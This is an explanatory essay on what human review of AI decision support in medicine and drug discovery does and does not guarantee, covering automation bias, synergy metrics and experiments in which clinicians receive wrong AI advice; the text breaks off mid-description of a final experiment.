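# Human review of AI decision support in medicine and drug discovery: what it does and does not guarantee

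## What the human reviewer is asked to do

Decision support is software that offers a diagnosis, a risk score, a treatment suggestion or a ranked list, and a person decides whether to act on it. Doctors use it to read scans and choose treatments, and drug companies use it to pick what to test in the laboratory. Both usually have a "human in the loop", a person who must review the AI's output before it takes effect. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) note that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians do this review, but consider it a poor safeguard themselves. They argue that a clinician already at the limits of time and attention cannot also reliably catch the errors of a complex system whose workings nobody at the bedside can see. Whether they are right depends partly on what the clinician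 is asked to do, and "human in the loop" is used for different tasks.

### A nodule and a list of proteins

Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist, a specialist in glands and hormones, who finds a thyroid nodule, or lump, on a patient's ultrasound in an ordinary clinic and thinks it is a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer. Up to half of people who have neck imaging turn out to have thyroid nodules, according to Clinical Thyroidology for the Public's *The AI "goalkeeper"*, and doctors reading an ultrasound often disagree about who needs a biopsy, the removal of a small sample for testing. The endocrinologist therefore has no firm standard for judging the AI's flag, and she probably can't see how the software arrived at it.

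The doctor signs either an order for the biopsy or a note explaining why she decided against it. Following the AI's recommendation to order it is much easier and involves only routine paperwork, but the patient may get needless and possibly harmful care. If she rejects the recommendation, which is called an override, she has to write the note and reassure the patient. If the AI was right, the patient's cancer goes untreated for longer and the doctor may be liable for the delay.

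In drug discovery, the reviewer decides which of an AI system's suggestions to test. Suppose a company wants to treat a disease that scars the lungs and needs a drug target, a molecule in the body, usually a protein, for the drug to act on. An AI system analyzes genetic data, tissue measurements and published papers and ranks 200 proteins by how likely each one is to drive the disease. The laboratory can afford to test five. The biologist in charge might accept the top five. Or she might remove the second because blocking it would probably damage the heart, and add number 60 because of something she saw on an earlier project. She then signs a plan that commits money and several months of other people's work.

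Both jobs are hard to learn from because reviewers mostly get feedback on the options they accept. A biopsy usually shows whether an accepted flag was right, and an experiment gives some evidence of whether a chosen protein matters. When nobody samples a nodule or tests a protein, reviewers find out years later, or never, whether they were right to pass it over.

### Who decides, and when

In the thyroid clinic, the doctor considers the AI's advice along with everything else she knows, and nothing happens until she acts. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* describes the same arrangement for radiologists using PI-RADSAI, a system for finding prostate cancer on MRI scans. They confirm, change or reject the AI's assessment, using information about the patient that the software lacks.

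Other reviewers are asked to approve a draft that the AI has produced, correcting it before they sign. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies from 2015 to 2025 and found this arrangement in all 11 that dealt with documentation and administration. In one of the 11, the specialists who check the coding of medical records treated the AI's output as a "rough draft" and kept full responsibility for the final version. Unlike a doctor who ignores a piece of advice, a reviewer who only signs the draft still ends up with a complete document.

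When AI is used as a second reader, the radiologist reads the scan first, and the AI's reading then serves as a check on what the radiologist missed. Some other systems sort cases by how much human attention they get. Software for stroke care moves urgent scans to the front of the queue, while other systems handle the cases they can and pass the rest to a specialist. When software orders the queue, a person may well review every scan, but usually nobody reviews the order, so a patient wrongly placed at the back waits without anyone having approved it.

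Finally, the AI can act alone. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) describes a pilot that reduces human review in stages. An app from the startup Nolla Health scans a patient's face, scores the acne and recommends medication from a list of eight approved treatments. Doctors review the first 100 prescriptions before the pharmacy receives them. The next 400 go straight to the pharmacy, and a physician reviews them afterwards, once a week. From then on, a physician checks at least a tenth of prescriptions, once a month. Only the first 100 patients have a human in the loop, because the later checks might reveal a pattern of bad prescriptions but come too late to stop any particular one. A similar Utah pilot uses AI from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician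 verifies the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that about 10% go to a random safety review.

A product's label is a poor guide to what its human reviewer is asked to do. The American Medical Association maintains the billing codes that US doctors use, and its *CPT Appendix S* sorts medical AI into assistive, augmentative and autonomous software. The autonomous category has three levels. At the highest, the software starts treatment or further tests by itself and continues unless a physician steps in. At the middle level, it must leave a reasonable opportunity to stop the action. At the lowest, a physician must accept or reject each recommendation, so an "autonomous" product can have a human in the loop in the full sense.

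### How reviewers go wrong

Much of the vocabulary of human review comes from aviation. In 1951 Paul Fitts listed, for designers of air traffic control, what people do better and what machines do better. Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that combining a person and a machine creates a new system, with errors that neither would make alone. Policymakers, they argue, still reason from lists like Fitts's, and so expect that adding a flexible person to a consistent machine will produce a system that is both flexible and consistent.

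In the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, working with NASA, named one family of these errors automation bias. In *Automation bias*, they had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios that gave them chances to trust the automation wrongly. They defined the bias as using the machine's prompts in place of "vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to commission errors, in which someone acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no prompt.

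*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that shows both. In it, 80 students did a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions, although the experimenters had told them that the instruments were always right and the aid was not always right. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

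Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. A fairly reliable aid can cause automation bias and still be a net benefit, because it is right far more often than it is wrong. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a comparable medical experiment, in which correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%.

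In the thyroid clinic, a commission error is a biopsy that the doctor orders only because of a false flag. An omission error is a cancer she misses because the software didn't flag it. Requiring her to approve every flag doesn't prevent omission errors, because in those cases there is no flag to approve. The biologist has the same problem with any protein that the AI left off its list.

Reviewers also make the opposite error, under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring correct AI advice, as when the endocrinologist dismisses a flag on a malignant nodule. The number of overrides is therefore a bad measure of how careful a reviewer is. A doctor who overrides a third of the flags may be catching errors or creating them, and only the patients' later outcomes can show which.

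### Two tests of a successful review

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, propose two ways to judge whether oversight has worked. On one test, the person and the AI together must do better than the AI alone. On the other, they must do no worse than the person would have done unaided. Schlicker and colleagues count oversight as successful if it meets either condition, but an arrangement can easily pass one and fail the other. These invented figures show how:

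| Correct decisions per 100 cases | AI alone | Doctor alone | Doctor with AI | Better than the AI alone? | No worse than the doctor alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI | 95 | 80 | 90 | No | Yes |
| Weak AI | 60 | 80 | 70 | Yes | No |
| Well-matched AI | 85 | 80 | 90 | Yes | Yes |

With the strong AI, the hospital can truthfully say that the software helped its doctors make ten more correct decisions in every hundred. The AI alone would have made another five correct decisions, because the doctors changed right answers to wrong ones five more times than they corrected wrong answers. With the weak AI, the doctors raise the number of correct decisions from 60 to 70, but they would do better without the software. Schlicker and colleagues saw both patterns in one experiment with recorded heart sounds, as the AI's reliability fell. The last row shows synergy, which means that doctors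 and AI do better together than either does alone.

Which test matters depends on the realistic alternative. If nobody would let the AI run unsupervised, the natural comparison is with a doctor working without AI. Once unsupervised AI is a real option, as it now is for acne in Utah, the comparison with the AI alone is needed too. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI alone can now outperform people who have access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks, though such tasks leave out much of what clinicians do.

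Most research has compared people working with AI against people working without it. Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies, and 86 made this comparison. Of those 86, 67 were diagnostic studies, and 36 of the 67 also reported how the AI performed alone. They classed the results of 121 of the 140 studies as positive, but warn against reading that count as a measure of how well people and AI work together. The count also doesn't measure what the human adds.

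Both tests also depend on what is counted. For example, an AI working alone on 1,000 nodules, 50 of them malignant, might find 48 of the cancers and raise 200 false alarms. A doctor reviewing its output might then dismiss 120 of the false alarms, but also four of the cancers it found. Correct decisions would rise from 798 to 914, so the review would clearly pass the comparison with the AI, but missed cancers would rise from two to six.

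### What "guarantee" can mean

Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine reasons why a lawmaker might want a person in the loop, including correcting errors, stopping the system in an emergency, slowing it down, protecting the dignity of the people it affects, saving jobs and having someone to hold legally responsible. They argue that nobody can tell whether the person is succeeding unless someone has decided what the person is there to do. In medicine, people who say that human review guarantees something usually mean one of four things: fewer wrong decisions, better outcomes for patients, detection of a failing system, or someone to hold responsible.

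Human review can reduce errors and still leave a great many. Crootof, Kaminski and Price recount how Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse people of fraud. An audit found that 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a human reviewer took part. The cases may have differed in other ways, so the reviewers may not deserve all the credit for the lower rate. To do much better than this in a clinic, a reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene, according to the commentary that Duke Health presents in *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*. The endocrinologist probably has the authority, but it is much less clear whether she has the time.

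A more accurate decision may also leave the patient no better off. Most types of thyroid cancer grow very slowly, so a correct diagnosis can lead to treatment for a cancer that would never have caused trouble. Researchers have to follow patients to learn whether review helps them, but few do. Strong and colleagues found 26 studies of treatment decisions and planning, which one would most expect to judge effectiveness by what happened to patients, but only four did.

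A doctor who can catch a system's individual errors may still not notice that the system has begun to fail. Suppose the thyroid tool drops from 95% correct to 85% after a software update. A doctor who sees 20 of its outputs a month would get about three wrong ones instead of one, and she would never learn that many of them were wrong. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* similarly says that doctors who examine the gut with AI assistance cannot inspect the training data or detect such drift independently. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to notice drift because they can track results across many patients.

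A reviewer's signature does reliably provide someone to hold responsible, however the law then treats that person. It does this even when the reviewer had no real chance of catching the error, which is why Toro-Tobon and colleagues object to making clinicians "the final guarantors" of a system's safety. Holding the reviewer responsible can also draw attention away from the system. Crootof, Kaminski and Price give the example of the US destroyer John McCain, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had put an error-prone new navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let crew members transfer the steering from one station to another without realising it. The Navy charged him with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to building a modified version of the same system and installing it on its destroyers.

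## When a human check can add accuracy

A doctor's review doesn't change the decision when she accepts the AI's recommendation. Whether her review makes decisions more accurate therefore depends almost entirely on who is right when she and the AI disagree. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) express this as a count and apply it to seven medical datasets.

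### Eight ways a case can go

The count uses three facts about each case: whether the doctor was right before she saw the AI's output, whether the AI was right, and whether the final decision was right. A three-digit code records these in order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If the endocrinologist thinks a malignant nodule is harmless but orders a biopsy after the AI flags it, the case is 011. If she dismisses the flag, it is 010. There are eight of these "reliance patterns". The counts below come from a study of knee scans and a study of bowel examinations.

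| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Everyone was wrong throughout | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | Doctor and AI were both wrong, but the final decision was right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | The doctor rejected correct advice | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | The doctor gave up a wrong answer for correct advice | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | The doctor gave up a right answer for wrong advice | 21 | 540 |
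| 101 | The doctor rejected wrong advice | 202 | 954 |
| 110 | Doctor and AI were both right, but the final decision was wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 111 | Everyone was right throughout | 947 | 6,464 |

When the doctor overrides the AI, the case is coded 101 if she was right to do so and 010 if she was wrong. Human correction means that right overrides are more common than wrong ones (Pr(101) > Pr(010)). When she defers to the AI, the case is coded 011 if she was right to defer and 100 if she was wrong. Algorithmic correction means that deferring helps more often than it hurts (Pr(011) > Pr(100)).

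Suppose that the doctor never departs from an answer on which she and the AI agree, so that 001 and 110 never occur. Campagner and colleagues' Theorem 1 is that the pair then shows synergy exactly when human correction and algorithmic correction both hold. The proof is a subtraction. The final decision is right in patterns 001, 011, 101 and 111, and the AI is right in 010, 011, 110 and 111. Patterns 011 and 111 cancel, and 001 and 110 are zero by assumption, which leaves:

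Pr(final decision right) − Pr(AI right) = Pr(101) − Pr(010)

The same subtraction for the doctor's first judgement gives:

Pr(final decision right) − Pr(doctor right) = Pr(011) − Pr(100)

So the final decision is more accurate than the AI's exactly when human correction holds, and more accurate than the unaided doctor's exactly when algorithmic correction holds. This follows from arithmetic, regardless of how the doctor thinks, how the software works or whether their errors are related. In practice, doctors sometimes abandon an answer that the AI shares, so Campagner and colleagues' Theorem 4 requires each of the two differences to exceed Pr(110) − Pr(001).

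If the AI is more accurate than the doctor, her review adds accuracy when she is right in more than half of the cases where she overrides it. A more accurate AI is right in most of their disagreements, so if she is right in most of her overrides, the AI must have been right in most of the cases where she gave way. Those cases therefore need no separate test.

### Radiologists and knee scans

The knee data come from an experiment in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023). Twelve radiologists read 240 MRI scans with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. For half of the scans, they recorded a tentative diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and then confirmed or changed their own. Twelve radiologists reading 120 scans each would produce 1,440 readings, but the counts in the table add up to 1,548, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

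The radiologists' first diagnosis was right in 1,181 of the 1,548 readings (76%), the AI's in 1,242 (80%), and the final diagnosis in 1,196 (77%). Together, the radiologists and the AI therefore got 15 more readings right than the radiologists had at first, but 46 fewer than the AI.

Most of the loss comes from the overrides. Radiologist and AI disagreed in 507 readings, and the radiologist kept the first diagnosis in 440 of them. That was right 202 times and wrong 238 times, so human correction failed. In the other 67 disagreements the radiologist switched to the AI's diagnosis, which fixed 46 errors and introduced 21, so algorithmic correction held. The rest of the loss comes from 12 readings in which radiologists abandoned a diagnosis that the AI shared, 11 of them for the worse.

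The radiologists were right in 223 of their 507 disagreements with the AI, and a reviewer who always picked the right side would have reached 95% accuracy. But the radiologists couldn't tell those 223 readings from the other 284.

In the colorectal study, endoscopists working with AI were more accurate than either alone. Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, had 21 endoscopists diagnose bowel lesions from 504 video clips with help from a real AI tool. The endoscopists alone were right in 77% of readings and the AI in 73%, while the final diagnosis was right in 80%. When the endoscopists overrode the AI, they were right 79% of the time, and when they deferred to it, the AI was right 60% of the time.

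An extra three points may not be worth having. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) object in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that the usual definition of synergy ignores both the size of the gain and the time and effort required. The definition is also purely relative, so a bad doctor and a bad AI can show synergy by performing slightly better together than either does alone.

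### Why four of the pairs lost to the AI

Campagner and colleagues found synergy in three of their seven datasets. The AI was slightly less accurate than the doctors in those three and more accurate in the other four. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which most studies didn't find synergy.

Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". On their account, a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, users come to rely on it too much, and its errors go through. If that were what happened, the expensive pattern in the four failures should be 100, in which the doctor drops a right answer for wrong advice. Their own counts point the other way:

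| Dataset | Accuracy of doctor / AI / pair | Rejected correct advice (010) | Accepted wrong advice (100) | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Changed a wrong answer after correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76 / 80 / 77% | 238 | 21 | 91% | 16% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59 / 70 / 66% | 102 | 12 | 86% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73 / 83 / 78% | 649 | 75 | 85% | 37% |
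| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78 / 81 / 80% | 350 | 61 | 85% | 34% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83 / 80 / 84% | 345 | 141 | 78% | 34% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77 / 73 / 80% | 251 | 540 | 64% | 77% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79 / 78 / 88% | 9 | 5 | 90% | 81% |

In the four failures (the top four rows), doctors lost about six to eleven times as many right answers by rejecting correct advice as by accepting wrong advice. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer at least 84% of the time. The colorectal endoscopists accepted wrong advice far more often, but their review still added accuracy because they also accepted correct advice 77% of the time.

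The simpler and better-fitting explanation is that the doctors in the four failures weren't selective enough about overriding the AI. A doctor who never changes her mind overrides the AI in every disagreement, and if the AI is the more accurate of the two, most of those overrides are mistakes. The better the AI, the more selective she has to be. A strong AI might also make people less willing to correct it, but showing that would require giving comparable doctors AIs of different strengths.

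The two explanations call for different remedies. Campagner and colleagues recommend slowing reviewers down and having them judge before they see the AI's answer, a form of cognitive forcing. This is sensible when doctors defer too much to the AI, but it could make things worse when they already reject most of its correct advice.

Doctors in all seven datasets committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them less willing to change it. Cabitza and colleagues found that accuracy was higher when the AI's diagnosis came first, and that it then exceeded the accuracy of either the radiologists or the AI alone. The AI was also simulated in all four failures, so the researchers partly chose how far it outperformed the doctors. Both datasets with a real AI tool showed synergy, but the counts behind the impressive X-ray result add up to 288 readings, when seven orthopedists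 reading 12 images should produce 84.

### Why a fixed rule can't decide whom to trust

If doctors are poor at choosing when to override the AI, a hospital might prefer a fixed rule, such as "follow whoever is more confident". Peng and colleagues prove that any such rule does worse than both the doctor and the AI in some situations, unless it essentially always follows the same one. Their result covers every fixed rule that turns the doctor's and the AI's probabilities into a yes or a no. It assumes that both are calibrated, which means, for example, that 20% of the nodules to which either one assigns a 20% chance of malignancy are malignant.

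Suppose the AI assigns a 20% probability of malignancy to each of 100 nodules, and 20 of them are malignant. The doctor assigns 60% to 20 of these nodules, of which 12 are malignant, and 10% to the other 80, of which 8 are malignant. Both are perfectly calibrated. If each calls a nodule malignant when its probability is above 50%, the AI gets 80 right and the doctor gets 84. They disagree only on the 20 nodules to which the doctor assigned 60%. The rule selects the AI's answer for those nodules, because 20% is further from 50% than 60% is, so it also gets only 80 right.

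If we add another 100 nodules with the roles reversed, the doctor and the AI each get 164 of the 200 right, while the rule gets 160, as does averaging their probabilities. A hospital that had kept records of how such disagreements turned out would know to side with whoever gave the 60%, and would get 168 right. Another hospital's records might show that it is better to side with whoever gave the 20%. Calibration measures how often the doctor is right when she gives 60%, but you need to know how often she is right when she gives 60% and the AI gives 20%.

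Peng and colleagues identify one exception. A calibrated doctor is always right when she is completely certain, so it is safe to follow the AI by default and let her overrule it only then. It is also safe to follow the doctor by default and let a calibrated AI overrule her only when it is completely certain. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because the doctor may be right much less often than that in the cases where the AI disagrees with her.

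Doctors can examine the patient as well as apply a rule to two numbers. To know whether they do this well, the hospital needs the joint record, but Ferrario and colleagues point out that this record exists only once the truth is known. A doctor can't use it to decide which assessment to believe about the patient in front of her, and nobody knows how well an old record applies after a software update. In the thyroid clinic, the record would also be incomplete, because doctors usually don't order a biopsy after dismissing a flag.

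### Counting the same evidence twice

One way for a doctor to add accuracy is to have information that the AI lacks. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when this is enough. They divide the effect of AI advice into two parts:

gain from the advice = marginal value of the AI's information − cost of misusing it

The marginal value of the AI's output is what a perfect reasoner would gain from it beyond what she already knew. Real people gain less, and if they use the advice badly enough, it does more harm than good.

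A human check can add a lot of accuracy even when the AI is of little use alone. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects one person in 1,000, with a doctor and an AI that each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. Among 100,000 people, either one alone would flag 70 who are sick and 999 who are healthy, so a person flagged by one has only a 6.5% chance of being sick. If the doctor and the AI rely on unrelated evidence, they will both flag 49 of the sick and only about ten of the healthy. A person flagged by both then has an 83% chance of being sick, which could justify a treatment that one flag alone would not.

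But suppose the AI reads the same scan in the same way as the doctor. It then flags the same people, so the chance after two flags is still 6.5%. A doctor who takes the AI's agreement as independent confirmation will believe the chance is 83%. This mistake, treating two sources as separate when they share evidence, is called correlation neglect.

To see how the mistake plays out as AI improves, Amin and colleagues model knowledge as a collection of equally informative clues. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the doctor already has. Doctor and AI each average their own clues into an estimate. The doctor then combines the two estimates, giving each a weight that matches the number of clues behind it, as if no clue appeared in both. Her expected squared error comes to:

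1/T + 2λa/T²

Here *a* is the strength of the AI's evidence, *λ* is the overlap, and *T* is the combined strength of the AI's evidence, the doctor's evidence and what she already knew about such cases. The first term is the error she would have if all the evidence were separate. The second is the error that the overlap adds.

The table applies the formula to an invented doctor who has ten clues, plus background knowledge worth another ten. She has two thirds of the AI's clues.

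| AI's clues | Of which the doctor already has | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor who double-counts | Ideal reasoner with both estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.510 | 0.491 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.469 | 0.438 |

The weak AI in the first row gives the doctor one new clue, but it also leads her to count two she already had twice, which makes her slightly less accurate than she would be without it. With nine clues, the AI adds enough new information to outweigh the double-counting, and the pair is more accurate than either the doctor or the AI alone. With 12, the AI is more accurate without her. She still has two clues that it lacks, but when she combines its estimate with hers, the eight shared clues count for too much, and that outweighs the benefit of her two.

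In this example, the doctor and the AI together are more accurate than either alone when the AI has between about seven and eleven clues. That range depends on how many of the AI's clues the doctor also has. If she has fewer than half of them, even a weak AI helps her. If she has more than three quarters, either she or the AI does better alone than the two do together, however strong the AI is.

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is "ultimately unavoidable" if AI keeps improving and people keep using it in the same way. The second condition matters as much as the first. The ideal reasoner in the last column beats the AI in every row, so the doctor's contribution is negative because of double-counting. A doctor who learned which parts of the AI's evidence were new to her could keep adding accuracy for much longer.

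The result also assumes that the doctor knows exactly how reliable she and the AI are, gives the AI's estimate full weight, and errs only by ignoring the overlap. It assumes that the overlap stays constant as the AI improves, which is plausible if the AI keeps drawing at random on the same kinds of data, but not if it gains access to a new type of scan. Finally, the result measures accuracy by squared error, which treats overestimates and underestimates alike, although a missed cancer is usually worse than a needless biopsy.

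### How much weight people give the AI

Much the same team later tested a version of the model against data. This version covers yes-or-no decisions and lets people trust the AI too little or too much. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, saw the response of one of two AI models, and then gave a final answer. The workers were right 61% of the time before they saw the AI's response and 82% afterwards.

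The workers could have done better still, because they gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight an ideal reasoner would have. Those who worked with the stronger model, GPT-4o, reached 85%, while GPT-4o alone reached 88%. Double-counting wasn't the main problem. Kong and colleagues estimated an overlap of only about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, and rejected the hypothesis that workers ignored this overlap completely.

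Low trust limits the damage from double-counting. In Kong and colleagues' model, a person who ignores the overlap and trusts the AI fully can be harmed by a weak AI once the overlap passes 50%. At the workers' level of trust, the overlap would have to pass about 86%. But low trust also means that a strong AI on its own outperforms the human-AI pair sooner.

Kong and colleagues then simulated a better-calibrated worker, who chose between the two answers using only her own stated confidence and the AI's record on the question. With GPT-4o, this raised accuracy by 2.6 points, to just below that of GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the weaker AI, the simulated worker did 1.4 points worse than the real ones. Kong and colleagues' explanation is that the real workers added accuracy because they could read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning.

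None of these workers were clinicians, and the overlap in medicine could be much larger. A radiologist and an AI that look at the same X-ray share most of their evidence, while an endocrinologist who has examined the patient and knows her family history has more to add. Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in medical diagnosis to future work.

### When nobody knows how good the AI is

Drug discovery researchers often lack even a reliable figure for the AI's accuracy. A biologist can have an AI rank 200 proteins in an afternoon, but checking any one of its predictions takes months in the laboratory. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when someone in this position can be sure of doing better with the AI's predictions than without them. They assume that she knows how reliable she is and how closely the AI's predictions track her own,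 but that she knows only a minimum for how closely they track the truth.

Whether a person can safely use an AI's prediction to improve her own estimate depends on whether the two tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors are unrelated, or tend to go in opposite directions, she has a safe strategy. She works out what the AI would predict if it merely echoed her, compares that with its actual prediction, and shifts her estimate a little in the direction of the difference. If they tend to err in the same direction, this strategy is guaranteed to be safe only when the AI is informative enough, and her own judgement noisy enough, to outweigh the shared error. Byun and Wilder regard this second case as a step towards automation, because the case for using the AI then rests on the weakness of her judgement.

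Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On a benchmark of questions about future events, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96, where 1 is a perfect correlation. On forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments, it was 0.22. They then tried various prompts to make the AI's errors less like people's, including one that asked for contrarian reasoning. Of 12 combinations of prompt and task, only the contrarian prompt on the survey experiments made the correlation negative, at −0.34. Even then, combining the AI's forecasts with the human ones cut the average squared error only from 0.0052 to 0.0049.

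## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong advice

Researchers can measure how often doctors accept wrong advice by inserting errors into advice about cases whose answers are already known, then counting how many errors the reviewers miss. A hospital that wants to measure this among its own doctors has to wait for the AI to make mistakes and then identify them.

### Mammograms and a pretend AI

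In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each came with a grade that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct grade after a right suggestion | Correct grade after a wrong suggestion |
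|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to grade a mammogram correctly, but they still misgraded more than half.

The radiologists also rejected correct advice. When the suggestion was correct, each group still misgraded about a fifth of the mammograms, which they could do only by rejecting the suggestion. If these percentages hold for the 40 mammograms, the three groups graded about 62%, 64% and 71% of them correctly. A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have graded 70% correctly, more than two of the three groups did.

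The drop from 80% to 20% probably overstates the harm that wrong advice did. The radiologists never graded mammograms without suggestions, a limitation that the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. If the inexperienced radiologists would have graded 50% correctly unaided, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 30 points and right advice raised it by 30. If they would have graded only 30% correctly, wrong advice lowered it by ten points.

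AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 pilot study that includes the missing comparison. A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret mammograms unaided, and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious regions and gave each a score. The tool's errors were real, not planted by the researchers, but the 60 cases included an unusually large number of them: 14 cancers that it missed and 14 normal mammograms that it marked.

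On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI, or from about ten cancers to five or six. These are omission errors, and they happened even though the readers could see the whole mammogram. Eye tracking showed that the readers looked slightly less at these cases with the AI, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That change is tiny next to the 32-point drop in detection, so reduced looking may explain only a small part of it.

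Readers correctly cleared 39% of the normal mammograms that the tool marked when they used it, compared with 21% when they did not. This improvement is surprising because the marks were false alarms, but readers may have taken a low score as reassurance. In an example that AuntMinnie shows, the tool marked three places on a normal mammogram, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two.

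### An AI that gets worse

The heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues tested whether clinicians would notice a system failing. Its 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 experienced doctors. They classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI that, according to their instructions, had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, the researchers had edited the advice so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. Most of the errors in the first three blocks were false alarms, while the last block had five false alarms and five missed abnormalities. In the last block, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was failing.

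In the first block, the participants were right 81% of the time, below the AI's 90%. As the AI's accuracy fell to 60% and then 50%, theirs fell too, staying above the AI's but below their own unaided accuracy. In the last block they were right 58% of the time, not much better than chance.

Half of the participants recorded their own judgement before they saw the AI's, as a form of cognitive forcing. These unaided judgements also served as the baseline. Their accuracy didn't fall significantly over the four blocks, so harder recordings probably don't explain the decline. The mismatched pictures probably don't explain it either, because participants saw the same pictures when they made their unaided judgements.

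Judging first didn't help overall, and in the last block participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's advice first. The AI was wrong about every recording in that block, so any participant whose first answer was right disagreed with it. The group that judged first ended up below its unaided accuracy, so it must have abandoned more right answers than it corrected wrong ones. Committing to an answer evidently doesn't determine how firmly people hold it, since the radiologists in the knee-scan experiment had the opposite problem and stuck to their first diagnosis when the AI's was better.

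Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants doubted themselves when they should have doubted the AI. Participants' confidence in their unaided judgements fell during the experiment, although those judgements remained about as accurate. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. The advertised 96% may have contributed to this.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said so. Yet participants had, on average, contradicted the AI on nearly six of the last ten recordings. People can apparently disagree with a system repeatedly without concluding that it has become less reliable.

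Over a third of the participants had not yet qualified. Schlicker and colleagues found that experience made no difference to the results, but they had only 11 experienced doctors and could easily have missed a difference. The blocks always came in the same order, so fatigue may have affected the results. But a fall from 90% to zero within 40 cases should be much easier to notice than the gradual drift that worries hospitals.

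### When doctors can see what happens to the patient

Schlicker's participants had to judge the AI by what they heard. Doctors might do better if they could also see how their patients fared. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments, with 223 physicians, in which they could see these outcomes.

Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were worthless because the drug had the same effect on both groups. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered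 whether or not they were treated. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

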